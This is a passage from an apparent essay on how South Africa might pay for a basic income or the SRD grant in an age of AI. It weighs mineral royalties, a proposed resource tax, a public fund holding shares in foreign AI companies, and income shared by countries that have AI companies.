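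Minerals cannot move, and some may become more valuable as the world builds more machines. But South Africa's mineral and petroleum royalties have fallen from R25 billion in 2022/23 to an expected R12 billion this year. The resource tax proposed by the Institute for Economic Justice would raise about three times this year's royalties, roughly the cost of the SRD grant.

A public fund could buy shares in foreign AI companies and pay South Africans from its share of the profits. With a return of 4% a year, South Africa would need a fund of about R900 billion to pay for the SRD grant. To pay everyone R2,690 a month, it would need about R51,000 billion, or six times its GDP. Norway has more than $300,000 per person in its fund because it saved its oil income for decades. South Africa's government will borrow R301 billion this year, so it would have to start its fund with borrowed money or new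 taxes.

The remaining possibility is that the countries with AI companies share their income with the rest, as some supporters of a global basic income propose. Recipients would have even less bargaining power with a foreign government than with their own. South Africa's unemployed could vote for the government that paid them, and they had relatives among its taxpayers. They have no vote in the United States, which cut most of its funding for South Africa's HIV programme in 2025.
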